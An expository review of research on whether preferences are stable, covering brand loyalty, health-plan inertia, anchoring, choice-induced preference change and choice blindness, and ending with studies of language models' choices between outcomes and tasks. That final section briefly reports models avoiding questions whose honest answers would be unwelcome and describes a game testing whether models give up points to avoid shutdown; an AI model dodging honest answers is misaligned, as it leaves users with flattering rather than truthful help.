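Here α_j is the household's lasting taste for brand j, p_j is the price, and ε_j is noise. L_j is 1 if the household bought brand j the last time it bought one of the brands in the study, and 0 otherwise. If γ is positive, buying a brand makes the household more likely to buy it again. Each household has its own values of α, β and γ.

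Minute Maid accounted for 43 per cent of orange juice purchases. Households that had just bought it on discount bought it again 74 per cent of the time, only slightly less than the 78 per cent for all Minute Maid purchases. Dubé and colleagues think this suggests inertia, but the evidence is weak. Households that buy Minute Maid on discount probably like it more than other households do, so a fixed taste could also explain why they buy it again.

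The result therefore depends on how well the model describes differences in taste. Most earlier studies assumed that tastes for each brand follow a bell curve. If some households love a brand and others dislike it, a bell curve puts too many households in the middle, and the model may then use γ to explain why some always buy the brand and others never do. Dubé and colleagues combined several bell curves so that tastes could have more than one peak. They found two peaks for Shedd's margarine, for example. The evidence of inertia remained, and going from five curves to ten did not improve the fit.

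They also shuffled the order of each household's shopping trips. If γ were only making up for a poor description of lasting tastes, it should improve the model's fit just as much on the shuffled data. On their scale of fit, a gain of 5 points makes a model about 150 times more probable relative to its rival. For orange juice, including γ improved the fit by 94 points with the trips in their real order, but by only 25 when they were shuffled. For margarine, it did not improve the fit on the shuffled data. The researchers conclude that γ is not standing in for lasting tastes, but the 25-point gain on the shuffled orange juice data suggests that it may partly have done so.

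Shuffling would also break up runs caused by drifting tastes, so Dubé and colleagues needed other tests to rule out drift. One test used the prices each household faced at its previous purchase, which can't change what the household likes today but may have changed what it bought then. Adding those prices to a model without γ improved the fit for orange juice by 139 points, as expected if past purchases affect current choices. But past prices may also affect what a household expects to pay in future, which could influence its choice now.

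The other test compared inertia after discounted and full-price purchases. A household that switches brands because of a discount has not changed its taste, so if drifting tastes caused the inertia, the household should switch back when the price rises. Inertia was about as strong after a discount as after a full-price purchase for orange juice, and only slightly weaker for margarine. The test assumes that shops don't time their discounts to match changes in households' tastes. It also can't fully rule out drift, because a household that was already starting to prefer a brand is more likely to buy it on discount.

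### Search and learning

A shopper may also stay with a brand to avoid the effort of searching, as in Stigler and Becker's account of habit. Shop displays make a brand easier to find, so if search effort caused the inertia, a display for a rival brand should have weakened it. Dubé and colleagues found that displays increased sales of the displayed orange juice but left inertia almost unchanged. They couldn't run this test on margarine, which shops rarely put on display.

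Alternatively, she may know how good her usual brand is but be unsure about the others, in which case inertia should fade as she gains experience. Yet households whose main shopper was over 35 showed no less inertia than younger ones, and inertia didn't fall as a household bought a brand more often. These brands had been on sale for years, so many households may have finished learning about them before the records began. Other researchers have found that shoppers learn a lot about new products.

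Dubé and colleagues conclude that their data fit a form of loyalty in which past purchases change preferences. We can express the strength of this loyalty in money by dividing γ by a household's sensitivity to price. For orange juice, the median household behaved as if switching brands cost it an extra $0.56, or 21 per cent of the average price. For a quarter of households, the figure was more than $1.15.

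### Newer tests of brand loyalty

More recent research suggests that the size of state dependence estimates can vary greatly with how the model treats the start of the data. Households have a purchase history before the records begin, so the researcher has to decide which brand each one was loyal to at that point. A household usually likes that brand, so treating the brand as unrelated to taste confuses habit with taste again. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020) found in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* that popular shortcuts can make the estimate wrong by a factor of as much as 2 to 2.5.

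Their solution estimates the starting brand along with the rest of the model. It assumes that prices and choices had already settled into a stable pattern when the records began. This is plausible for established groceries, but less so for a brand launched a few months earlier.

Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, do not assume a particular shape for the distribution of tastes. They calculate a range within which the extent of brand loyalty must lie, rather than a single estimate. They show that adding restrictions from economic theory, and instruments that shift past purchases without affecting tastes, can narrow this range.

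*Exploiting the Choice-Consumption Mismatch* proposes using cases in which people consume something other than what they chose. For example, a car hire company might give a customer who booked a small car a large one at no extra cost. If customers who get such upgrades at random are more likely to book a large car next time than those who don't, their earlier tastes can't explain the difference.

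### People who move between states

When people move house, the brands, prices and advertising they see all change at once. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) combined purchase records with information about where people in the United States had lived. Brands' market shares differ widely between states, so the economists asked whether people who had moved bought like those in their old state or their new one.

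When people move to another state, about 60 per cent of the gap between a brand's share of their purchases and its share in the new state closes immediately. The rest takes more than 20 years to halve. Suppose a brand has a 30 per cent share in the state people leave and a 50 per cent share in the state they move to. Its share of their purchases will be about 42 per cent just after the move and no more than about 46 per cent twenty years later.

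The immediate change in what movers buy comes from their new environment, since their past is still the same. Much of the difference between their earlier purchases and those of people in other states came from what local shops stocked and charged, though an observer in the old state might have attributed those purchases entirely to taste.

The slow change fits a habit built on a stock of past experience that wears off gradually, as in Becker and Murphy's model. It is harder to explain with a fixed taste, because the remaining gap would then stay open for life. A habit that depends only on the last purchase doesn't fit, because someone who buys coffee every month would then adapt much faster. If the gap closes at a constant rate, a half-life of 20 years means that it shrinks by about 3.4 per cent a year.

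These conclusions depend on movers having had similar tastes to people who stayed. If people tend to move to places where they already like the local brands, some of the gap that seems to close immediately never existed. Bronnenberg and colleagues also had no record of what movers had bought in their old states decades earlier, so they had to assume that past differences between states resembled present ones. If a brand was much less popular in the old state thirty years ago than it is today, the calculation will overestimate how much of it people who left back then had bought.

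The study also doesn't isolate the effect of buying a brand. People who grow up in a state see its advertisements and eat what their parents buy, and either could shape their tastes before they buy anything for themselves. Laboratory experiments can test more directly whether choosing something makes people like it more.

### Staying in a health plan

Someone who buys orange juice has to pick up a carton each time, but an employee can often keep her health insurance by doing nothing. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large firm that had made major changes to its employees' insurance. In LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), he describes a comparison between two groups of about 1,500 new employees with almost identical demographics.

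One group joined the year before premiums for comprehensive insurance rose, and the other joined the year they rose. Many people in the first group already had comprehensive insurance, which was their default for the new year. People in the second group, choosing for the first time at the higher premiums, were much less likely to take it. If the first group had kept it only because they thought it was worth the new price, similar newcomers should have chosen it about as often.

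Handel also built a model that included employees' health risks and risk aversion. He estimated that inertia cost them $2,032 a year on average, because they didn't switch when another plan became better for them.

Inertia of this kind can look like a strong preference. Suppose comprehensive insurance costs an employee $2,000 a year more than a basic plan and saves her $500 a year on average in medical bills. If she keeps it, an economist might infer that she will pay $1,500 a year to avoid risk. But if she never opened the letter about the new premiums, staying in the plan is no evidence of her current attitude to risk.

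The comparison assumes that the two groups had similar tastes as well as similar demographics. It also can't show whether employees failed to notice the change or noticed it but found switching too much trouble. The firm could find out by sending a reminder to a random half of its staff, then simplifying the form for a random half of those reminded and a random half of the rest. Reminders would help employees who hadn't noticed the change, and a simpler form would help those put off by the paperwork.

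*Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* found strong inertia in California's public insurance exchange too, with a switching cost equal to 44 per cent of average premiums. In such a model, the switching cost is the saving that would get someone to change plans, not a fee she pays. Someone who keeps her plan unless switching would save her $2,000 has a switching cost of $2,000, even if the paperwork would take her only an hour.

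## Experiments that create or shift preferences

Purchase records usually begin after people have formed their tastes, so they can't show whether a household had any preference between two brands before it first chose one. Experimenters can study that moment directly by asking people to value something unfamiliar, or by misleading them about what they chose, and then checking whether their later answers are consistent with that first valuation or the false choice.

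Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference while answering or choosing, rather than retrieving one they already have. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, contrast this with the usual assumption in economics that preferences exist beforehand. They write that most researchers take a middle position, in which people construct preferences when they are new to something. *The Construction of Preference* explains that if a person's preference changes with how the options are described or how she is asked, she can't be maximising a utility function over the options themselves.

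### Arbitrary first answers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, students said whether they would buy it for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Psychologists call this starting number an anchor.

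In an experiment in "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), students said whether they would buy each of several products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a better wine above an ordinary one.

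The students may have been unsure what the products cost in shops. The researchers therefore turned to something with no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched sound played through headphones. After hearing it for 30 seconds, some of the 132 participants said whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, others said whether they would for 50 cents, and a third group was asked neither question. All participants then stated the smallest payment they would accept for listening to 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the sound, three times each.

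The average price was 40 cents after the low anchor, 60 cents after the high one and 44 cents without an anchor. Prices also rose sensibly with duration, from 28 cents for 10 seconds to 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for 60 seconds. The gap between the anchor groups did not close over the nine rounds, even though people kept hearing the sound.

The order of the questions could have a similar effect. In an experiment with longer sounds and higher payments, some people priced 100 seconds first, then 300, then 600, while others priced them in the reverse order. The two groups' first prices were fairly close, at $3.78 for 100 seconds and $5.16 for 600. The first group then raised its price as the sounds got longer, and the second lowered its price as they got shorter, so for the same 300 seconds the first group asked $5.56 and the second $3.65.

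The first anchor also outweighed later ones. One group considered offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different sounds, and another considered the same offers in reverse order. For the third sound, the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, even though it had just considered an offer of 90. The group that started at 90 cents asked for an average of 63 cents, after just considering an offer of 10.

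### Order without a prior preference

Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. Suppose Ann and Ben know only that 20 cents is too little for 30 seconds of the sound and 80 cents is plenty. A low anchor leads Ann to say 40 cents, and a high one leads Ben to say 60. Both remember their answers and think 10 seconds should cost 60 per cent as much and 60 seconds 140 per cent as much.

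| | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 24¢ | 40¢ | 56¢ |
| Ben | 36¢ | 60¢ | 84¢ |

If Ann and Ben repeat these prices in every round, an observer will find that each person's answers fit a utility function and that Ben reliably dislikes the sound more than Ann does. But they could have given each other's prices if they had seen each other's anchors. Neither the consistency of their answers nor the repetition is evidence that they valued the sound before anyone asked. Ariely and colleagues point out that a person who remembered all her earlier choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, whatever had determined her first choice.

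The repetition still has a structured cause, because the later answers all depend on the remembered first one. The experiments measured valuations within a single session, so they don't show how long that dependence lasts. If Ann forgets her price by next month, a new anchor could produce a new set of orderly answers.

People may also have had a stable view of how bad the sound was compared with other experiences, and been unsure only how to value it in money. When participants ranked the sound among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their anchors made no significant difference to where they placed it. In another test, 72 per cent of people who had started with a low anchor preferred the sound to having a finger squeezed in a vice, compared with 64 per cent of those who had started with a high one. That difference was not significant either, but with only 44 participants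 the test could easily have missed a true difference of 30 percentage points.

The effect also occurs without money. Some people said whether they would rather drink a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade or hear the sound for one minute, and others answered the same question about three minutes. To avoid the drink, the first group later accepted up to 82 seconds of sound on average, and the second accepted up to 162. A utility function has to specify trade-offs like these as well as rank familiar annoyances.

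### Weaker effects in later experiments

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), using random numbers from a computer instead of social security numbers. These are the average amounts people offered for a cordless keyboard in the two experiments.

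| Person's number | Ariely and colleagues | Fudenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $16.09 | $30.70 |
| Second fifth | $26.82 | $33.45 |
| Middle fifth | $29.27 | $32.33 |
| Fourth fifth | $34.55 | $33.37 |
| Highest fifth | $55.64 | $28.31 |

Fudenberg and colleagues asked two more groups for the lowest price at which they would sell six goods. Only two of the 12 correlations between a person's number and her price were significant, both at about 0.2, compared with correlations of 0.32 to 0.52 in the original experiment. When 108 people priced six simple lotteries, the highest correlation was 0.08. They conclude that anchoring is real but small, and that it disappears for more familiar things, which they take to include lotteries.

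Other results are mixed. One group of researchers used the original study's design and found smaller effects, while another found none in a field experiment with peanuts and sports cards. A replication of the experiment with unpleasant sounds also produced weaker, non-significant effects.

The type of anchor may explain some of the disagreement. In an earlier experiment that Fudenberg and colleagues cite, a third of participants thought an anchor from their social security number was informative. Someone with a stable preference could reasonably respond to a number if she thought it was informative about the product.

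In *Anchoring in economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than in the early studies. Effects were larger in studies that used non-random anchors and in those run outside the laboratory, but financial incentives made no discernible difference. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a wider review, found a large average effect even after correcting for publication bias, but the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or people had incentives to answer well. The reviews disagree about incentives, but both suggest that a meaningless number usually moves valuations much less than the original threefold differences imply.

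The argument about order doesn't depend on how large the anchoring effect is, because a passing mood or a misread question could also determine the first answer that a person gives and later remembers.

### Judgements that adjust to each other

Anchoring experiments influence a preference from outside, but preferences may also shift because a person is trying to reach a decision. In the standard model of choosing between jobs, a person scores features such as salary and office space, weights the scores by importance and adds them up. Her opinions of the features determine her choice, and her choice doesn't affect those opinions.

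Constraint-satisfaction models allow influence in both directions. They represent each judgement as a node in a network, with a number called its activation. Positive links connect judgements that support each other, and negative links connect those that conflict. The network updates the activations repeatedly until they stop changing.

Here is a small example. One job offers a private office and the other a higher salary, and on their own the person rates these features at 0.7 and 0.6. A third node represents her choice, with positive values favouring the job with the office. In each round, the network first updates the choice and then the two features:

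choice = 0.5 × (office − salary)

office = 0.7 + 0.5 × choice

salary = 0.6 − 0.5 × choice

| Round | Choice | Office | Salary | Gap between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.738 | 0.563 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.088 | 0.744 | 0.556 | 0.188 |
| Settled | 0.100 | 0.750 | 0.550 | 0.200 |

Her slight liking for the office tips her towards that job. As she leans towards it, the office seems better and the salary less important, which tips her further, and by the end the gap has doubled.

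Suppose the job with the office is in a dull part of town, which subtracts 0.1 from the choice in every round. The network settles at −0.1, in favour of the other job, with the office and the salary both rated at 0.65. The location has changed her ratings of two unrelated features. A model that only adds up scores would predict the changed choice but not the changed ratings.

The networks researchers use have more nodes and different updating rules. *The dynamics of bidirectional thought* uses a network with two-way links to explain anchoring as well as these shifts in ratings, so the same kind of process could produce both.

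### The job-offer experiments

Experiments on such shifts measure people's judgements before they know what decision they will face. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked students to rate arguments in isolation. The students then reached a verdict in a complex legal case that depended on those arguments, and rated them again.

In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak adapted the method to preferences. Eighty students at UCLA rated the desirability of possible job features from −5 to 5 and their importance from 0 to 8. They then imagined offers from two department store chains. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but a salary slightly below average and little holiday. Bonnie's Best offered more money and holiday, but a cubicle and a 40-minute commute.

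For half the students, the job at Splendor was in a lively area and the job at Bonnie's Best was in a dull one. For the other half, the locations were swapped. When Splendor had the lively area, 92 per cent chose it, and when Bonnie's Best did, 72 per cent chose Bonnie's Best. After choosing, students rated the features of their chosen job more highly than before and those of the other job less highly, even though location did not affect the value of an office or a salary.

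Dissonance theory holds that people adjust their preferences only after committing to a choice, to feel better about what they gave up. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore told 80 students to postpone their decision because another company might buy one of the chains, and measured their ratings during the wait. The ratings combined desirability and importance on a scale from −1 to 1, with lower scores favouring Bonnie's Best. Among students who later chose that chain, ratings moved from −0.11 to −0.23 during the wait, and to −0.27 after the decision.

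The ratings of those who later chose Splendor hardly changed during the wait, from 0.07 to 0.08, and then rose to 0.11. Only one of the two groups therefore provides evidence of a shift before commitment.

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) tested how long such shifts last. In their first experiment, 28 students rated job features before choosing a job, just after choosing and a week later. On the scale from −5 to 5, the average score in favour of the chosen job rose from 0.41 to 0.95, then fell to 0.10, which did not differ significantly from the starting level.

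In their second experiment, 82 students made two choices between jobs and rated the features again within about 15 minutes. By then the shift had disappeared in three of the four groups of choosers. It remained in the group that chose Bonnie's Best over Splendor, which contained 63 per cent of the students, so for that pair of jobs most people's ratings had not returned to their starting level.

Some of the rise and fall may also come from the wording of the questions. The questions just after the choice named the company, as in "At Bonnie's Best, you will be given a medium sized cubicle", while the earlier and later questions did not. A student might mind a cubicle less in a job she knows pays well. Simon and colleagues reply that this can't easily explain why all the ratings moved in the predicted direction. The exceptional group is also evidence against this explanation, since those students'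 ratings stayed shifted after the original wording returned.

The researchers describe the shifts as amplifying existing preferences rather than reversing them. People mostly chose the job that their first ratings already favoured, and the decision widened the gap. In the network, the shift can fade because it changes the activations and not the links. Once the person stops thinking about the choice, the office and the salary return to their starting levels of 0.7 and 0.6. This return is evidence that something more lasting lay underneath the shifts, although these experiments are often cited against stable preferences.

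### Choices that seem to change preferences

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced a test of whether choosing something makes people like it more. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They typically rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call the resulting gap the spread, and for decades they treated it as evidence that choice changes preferences.

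In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen proved that a spread between the ratings of chosen and rejected items can also appear when preferences are stable. Their proof assumes only that ratings are noisy and that choices depend at least partly on what people truly like. If a person gives two items equal ratings, she may still like one more, and she is more likely to choose that one. Her choice therefore provides information that wasn't in her first ratings, and her second ratings will tend to favor the item she chose.

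Suppose Ann's true liking for each of many posters is equally likely to be 5 or 7, and each rating she gives is equally likely to be one point too high or too low. A poster she rates at 6 is then equally likely to be a 5 or a 7. When she chooses between two posters she has rated at 6, their true values differ half the time, and in those cases she takes the 7. The posters she takes therefore have an average true value of 6.5, and those she rejects have an average of 5.5. When she rates them again, the chosen posters rise by half a point on average and the rejected ones fall by half a point, even though her liking for each poster has not changed.

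More generally, if the noise in the second ratings averages out to zero, then

average spread = (2q − 1) × average difference in true liking within the pairs

where q is the probability that she chooses the item she truly prefers, assumed to be the same for every pair that differs. In the example, q is 1 and the average difference is 1 point, so the spread is 1 point. It disappears only if her choices are unrelated to her preferences, or if equal ratings always mean equal liking.

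Experimenters can control for this artefact by comparing the usual order with one in which people rate everything twice before choosing. Ann's posters would show the same one-point spread in both orders, and in the second order her choice can't have caused it. Only a larger spread in the usual order would be evidence that choosing changed her preferences.

Another solution is to make the choice uninformative. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) describes an experiment in which people chose between hidden holiday destinations and learned which one they had picked only after pressing a key. They still came to rate their "chosen" destinations more highly, although chance had assigned them.

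Enisman and colleagues combined the experiments that avoid the artefact in a 2021 meta-analysis and concluded that choices do change preferences. The effect is therefore probably real, but Brehm's original design can't measure its size. Hornsby and Love also cite evidence that the effect can be long-lasting, unlike the brief shifts in the job-offer experiments.

The artefact could also affect those experiments, because the researchers grouped students by the job they chose. A student's choice may have reflected tastes that her first ratings missed, so her later ratings would move towards the chosen job even if her preferences hadn't changed. But that shift should have been just as large a week later, and by then it had disappeared. Noise in the first ratings therefore can't be the whole explanation, though a passing mood could have affected both the choice and the ratings soon after it.

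### Learning from one's own choices

Hornsby and Love propose a model in which each choice leaves a permanent trace. An agent has an ideal point among the possible options, such as a favourite level of bitterness in beer, and is more likely to choose an option the closer it lies to that point. With two options, x and y,

P(x) = exp(−γd_x) / (exp(−γd_x) + exp(−γd_y))

where d is an option's distance from the ideal point and γ measures how strongly distance affects the choice. After each choice, the agent moves its ideal point in the direction that makes the choice it has just made more likely. The model is error-driven, because the move is larger when the choice was less expected.

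Suppose a drinker's ideal bitterness starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bar sells one beer at 0.8 and another at 0.2, so she is equally likely to choose either. With γ at 5 and a learning rate of 0.02, choosing the bitter beer once by chance moves her ideal point to 0.6 and raises her chance of choosing it again to 73 per cent. Choosing it a second time moves her ideal point only to about 0.65 and raises the chance to 82 per cent.

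In the full model, options have several attributes, and the agent also learns which ones to pay attention to. Hornsby and Love simulated 10,000 choices between two types of option that were alike on one attribute and different on another. The agent started with no preference, happened to choose one type more often at first, and ended up strongly preferring it. An observer who saw only the later choices would find a stable and coherent preference, although chance had determined its direction.

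The model also predicts that a choice will affect people's views of things they have never chosen. In one experiment, participants voted for one of two candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. When they later learned the chosen candidate's position on an issue such as abortion, they became more likely to agree with it, whether it was left-wing or right-wing. Because they voted before learning the position, their views on the issue can't have determined their vote. But they may have wanted to appear consistent, or have treated the candidate as a source of good advice.

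Hornsby and Love also cite a study of 283,000 British shoppers, who were more likely to repeat a choice the more often they had already repeated it. On its own this is weak evidence for the model because, as Heckman's urns showed, fixed differences in taste can produce the same pattern.

### Choice blindness

People can also come to prefer something they never chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most participants failed to notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made, which the researchers call choice blindness. Hornsby and Love describe a similar experiment in which people tasted jams, picked a favourite and then justified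 choosing a different jam that the experimenters had swapped in.

Failing to notice a swap shows that people remember their choices poorly or trust the experimenter more than their memory. It doesn't show that they had no preference, since someone may like one face more and still forget which of two strangers she picked. Her later choices matter more for stability. In a follow-up by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, participants saw the same pairs again and became more likely to choose the face they had rejected.

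In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, including Hall and Johansson, tested whether such changes last. They secretly altered some of the participants' answers to political questions to support the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was larger among those who had been asked to give arguments for those answers.

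Noise can mislead researchers here as well. A person whose first answer was a slip is more likely to accept the opposite answer as her own, and her next answer will be closer to it even though she hasn't changed her mind. Researchers who looked only at accepted alterations would therefore be partly selecting such slips. They can avoid this problem by choosing at random which issues to alter and comparing all the altered issues, including those where people noticed the change, with similar unaltered ones.

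Strandberg's comparison of the two groups also suggests that people partly persuaded themselves, because slips can't explain why giving arguments would make the shift larger. A survey that collected only the later ratings could then record a fairly settled attitude that the experimenters had originally made up.

### How a defender of stable preferences can answer

A defender of stable preferences can reply that these experiments deliberately use cases in which people have little basis for a preference. Few people have a price in mind for listening to a high-pitched tone, or firm views about which of two strangers is better-looking. Fudenberg and colleagues mention the argument that an average person with enough experience will have relatively fixed preferences for common goods. If preferences form mainly at first encounters, a shopper who has bought coffee for twenty years has had plenty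 of time to learn what she likes.

That answer is plausible, but the experience has to be of the right kind. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it. A coffee drinker tends to buy the brand she bought before, so she may have little experience of others. The Americans who had moved between states had decades of experience with groceries, yet their purchases still reflected where they used to live.

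Markets don't necessarily correct an arbitrary start either. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight students bid against each other to be paid for hearing the unpleasant sound. Bids within each group grew more similar over nine rounds, but groups given a 10-cent anchor did not converge with those given a $1 anchor. The average payment for a sound was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups. An economist who saw only one group might have taken its settled price as evidence of what people truly wanted. However, buyers in most markets haven't all just heard the same meaningless number, and the weaker replications are a reason not to generalise from 53 students.

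The strongest evidence for stable preferences is that many of the changes are small, temporary or limited to trade-offs that people rarely face. The job seekers' ratings mostly returned to where they had been, people with different anchors still agreed on which wine was better, and much of the spread in Brehm's design could come from stable preferences measured with noise. These results fit a lasting preference with temporary variation around it. The results from blind choices and altered political answers don't fit so easily, because the experimenters introduced a difference at random and it outlasted the choice itself, in the political case by a week.

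The job experiments also involved imaginary offers that students could forget as soon as the session ended. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when people keep returning to a decision, as someone might if she regrets her car every time she stops for petrol. People may not know whether their preferences have changed, so asking them may not help. In *Positive Illusions*, Wells and Iyengar (2005) followed graduating students through a year of job hunting to test whether people maintain an illusion of consistent preferences while their preferences vary.

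A better test would randomly assign people's first experience of something they will keep using, such as one of two unfamiliar teas, and then let them try both freely for a year. If people have lasting tastes that they only need to discover, the two groups should end up making similar choices. If the first experience creates the taste, each group should still favour the tea it started with, even among people who have drunk plenty of both.

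## Preferences of language models

Unlike a person, a language model has no record of its earlier answers if each question starts a new conversation. Researchers can therefore offer it the same two options twenty times without worrying that remembered answers will make its choices look consistent. Several groups have done this since 2025, and they disagree about whether the choices reflect one ranking, several rankings or none.

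### What "over time" means for a model

Before each token, the model computes a score for every token it could write next. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use the standard formula for turning these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ)

Here u_i is the score of token i, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the model can only answer "A" or "B", and A's score is higher by 1. It answers A 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5, and more than 99.9 per cent at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that it writes the token with the highest score approaches 100 per cent.

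A model running without randomness will repeat its answer when given the same prompt again, whether or not it has a preference. For example, a model that always writes "A", whatever the options are, gives perfectly consistent answers when retested this way.

Waiting before asking again doesn't help either. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its scores, and they stay the same between conversations, so the model will give the same probabilities for the same question next year. A person's mood and circumstances can change in a month, but with a model the researcher has to change something herself. Companies can also alter the models they host, which is one reason Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used only models whose weights anyone can download.

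| What changes between choices | What it means if the choice stays the same |
|---|---|
| Only the random draw | The model favours that answer to that exact question |
| The order, labels or wording | The choice doesn't depend on how the question presents the options |
| The earlier text in a conversation | The choice doesn't depend on that context |
| The stage of training | Further training left the preference in place |
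| The version of the model | The versions share a cause, such as similar training data |

Choice probabilities are easier to estimate for models than for human participants. The dispute over Tversky's gambles was partly about whether a student's 20 answers about the same pair were independent. Separate answers from a fixed model to the same question are independent by design, so a researcher can estimate the model's choice probabilities as precisely as she likes by asking more often. She then has to find out whether the probabilities for different questions are consistent with one another.

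### The case for one utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair ten times in each order. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, they used about 9,000, picking those likely to be most informative.

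They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own mean utility μ and its own variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

The researchers tested the fit on pairs they had left out, checking how often the model's usual choice was the outcome with the higher mean utility. The utilities predicted 92 per cent of these choices for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 50 per cent for a simulated model that chose at random. Accuracy was higher for models that did better on a general knowledge test (a correlation of 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

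If a model's answers about some pairs of outcomes predict its answers about others, that is good evidence of a structured cause, because unrelated noise can't produce this pattern. The cause may be nothing like caring about the outcomes. A model that always chose the description with the more pleasant wording would give equally coherent answers. A functionalist might still call that a preference, but it would be a preference about descriptions.

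Mazeika and colleagues also trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict an outcome's utility from the internal activity of some of the models as they read about that outcome alone. The probe did little better than chance in small models but nearly as well as the fitted utilities in large ones. So the internal activity of large models contains information about an outcome's rank before any comparison takes place. This doesn't establish that the model uses the information when it chooses, which researchers could test by altering that activity and seeing whether the choices change.

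The rankings partly carried over to open-ended questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

### Choosing tasks and then doing them

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. They used tasks because a model that chooses an object, such as a kayak, never receives it. They use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose one kind of task over another, and they take no position on whether models have feelings.

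In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, like putting 20 or 40 words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, like writing crossword clues. When the tasks needed equally long answers, models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. A general tendency to save words can't explain that difference.

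In another experiment, the researchers let models write whatever they liked, then composed questions that would lead to similar writing. When models chose which of two questions to answer, nearly all favoured these "leisure" questions over real ones from the website Quora. Between its most and least favoured types of question, a model would typically choose the favourite about 97 per cent of the time. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

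The last experiment used professional tasks from nine industries. Models favoured scientific and technical work over real estate. To save money, the researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

Wang and colleagues compare their design to experiments in which people receive what they choose. The comparison is only partly convincing. A person who picks the longer list of words gives up time she could have spent on something else, but it is unclear whether a model gives up anything. Wang and colleagues also cite Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who tried to get better work out of models by using their preferences as incentives and found no reliable effect. If a preference makes no difference to how hard a model works, it may be little more than a pattern in the model's choices.

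Another way to raise the stakes is to penalize a model for getting something it is trying to get. In the game used in *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), a model tries to earn points, but earning the maximum brings a penalty such as being shut down. This tests whether the model will give up points to avoid the penalty, which a ranking of two tasks can't test. The penalties exist only within the game, however, so a model may treat them as part of a story.

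Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models. For the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67. Part of this correlation came from position bias, a tendency to choose an option because it is listed first or second. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. For the professional tasks, the correlation without the seven most biased models was −0.25, which was also not significant.

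Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair as a description of the models' choices, but it doesn't show whether more capable models have more coherent rankings of tasks or are just less influenced by position.

### Choices between investments

Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models a narrower problem. Each model had to choose, with a single token, between investments that differed in expected return and standard deviation. In one example, option A has an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, while option B's are 12 and 20 per cent.

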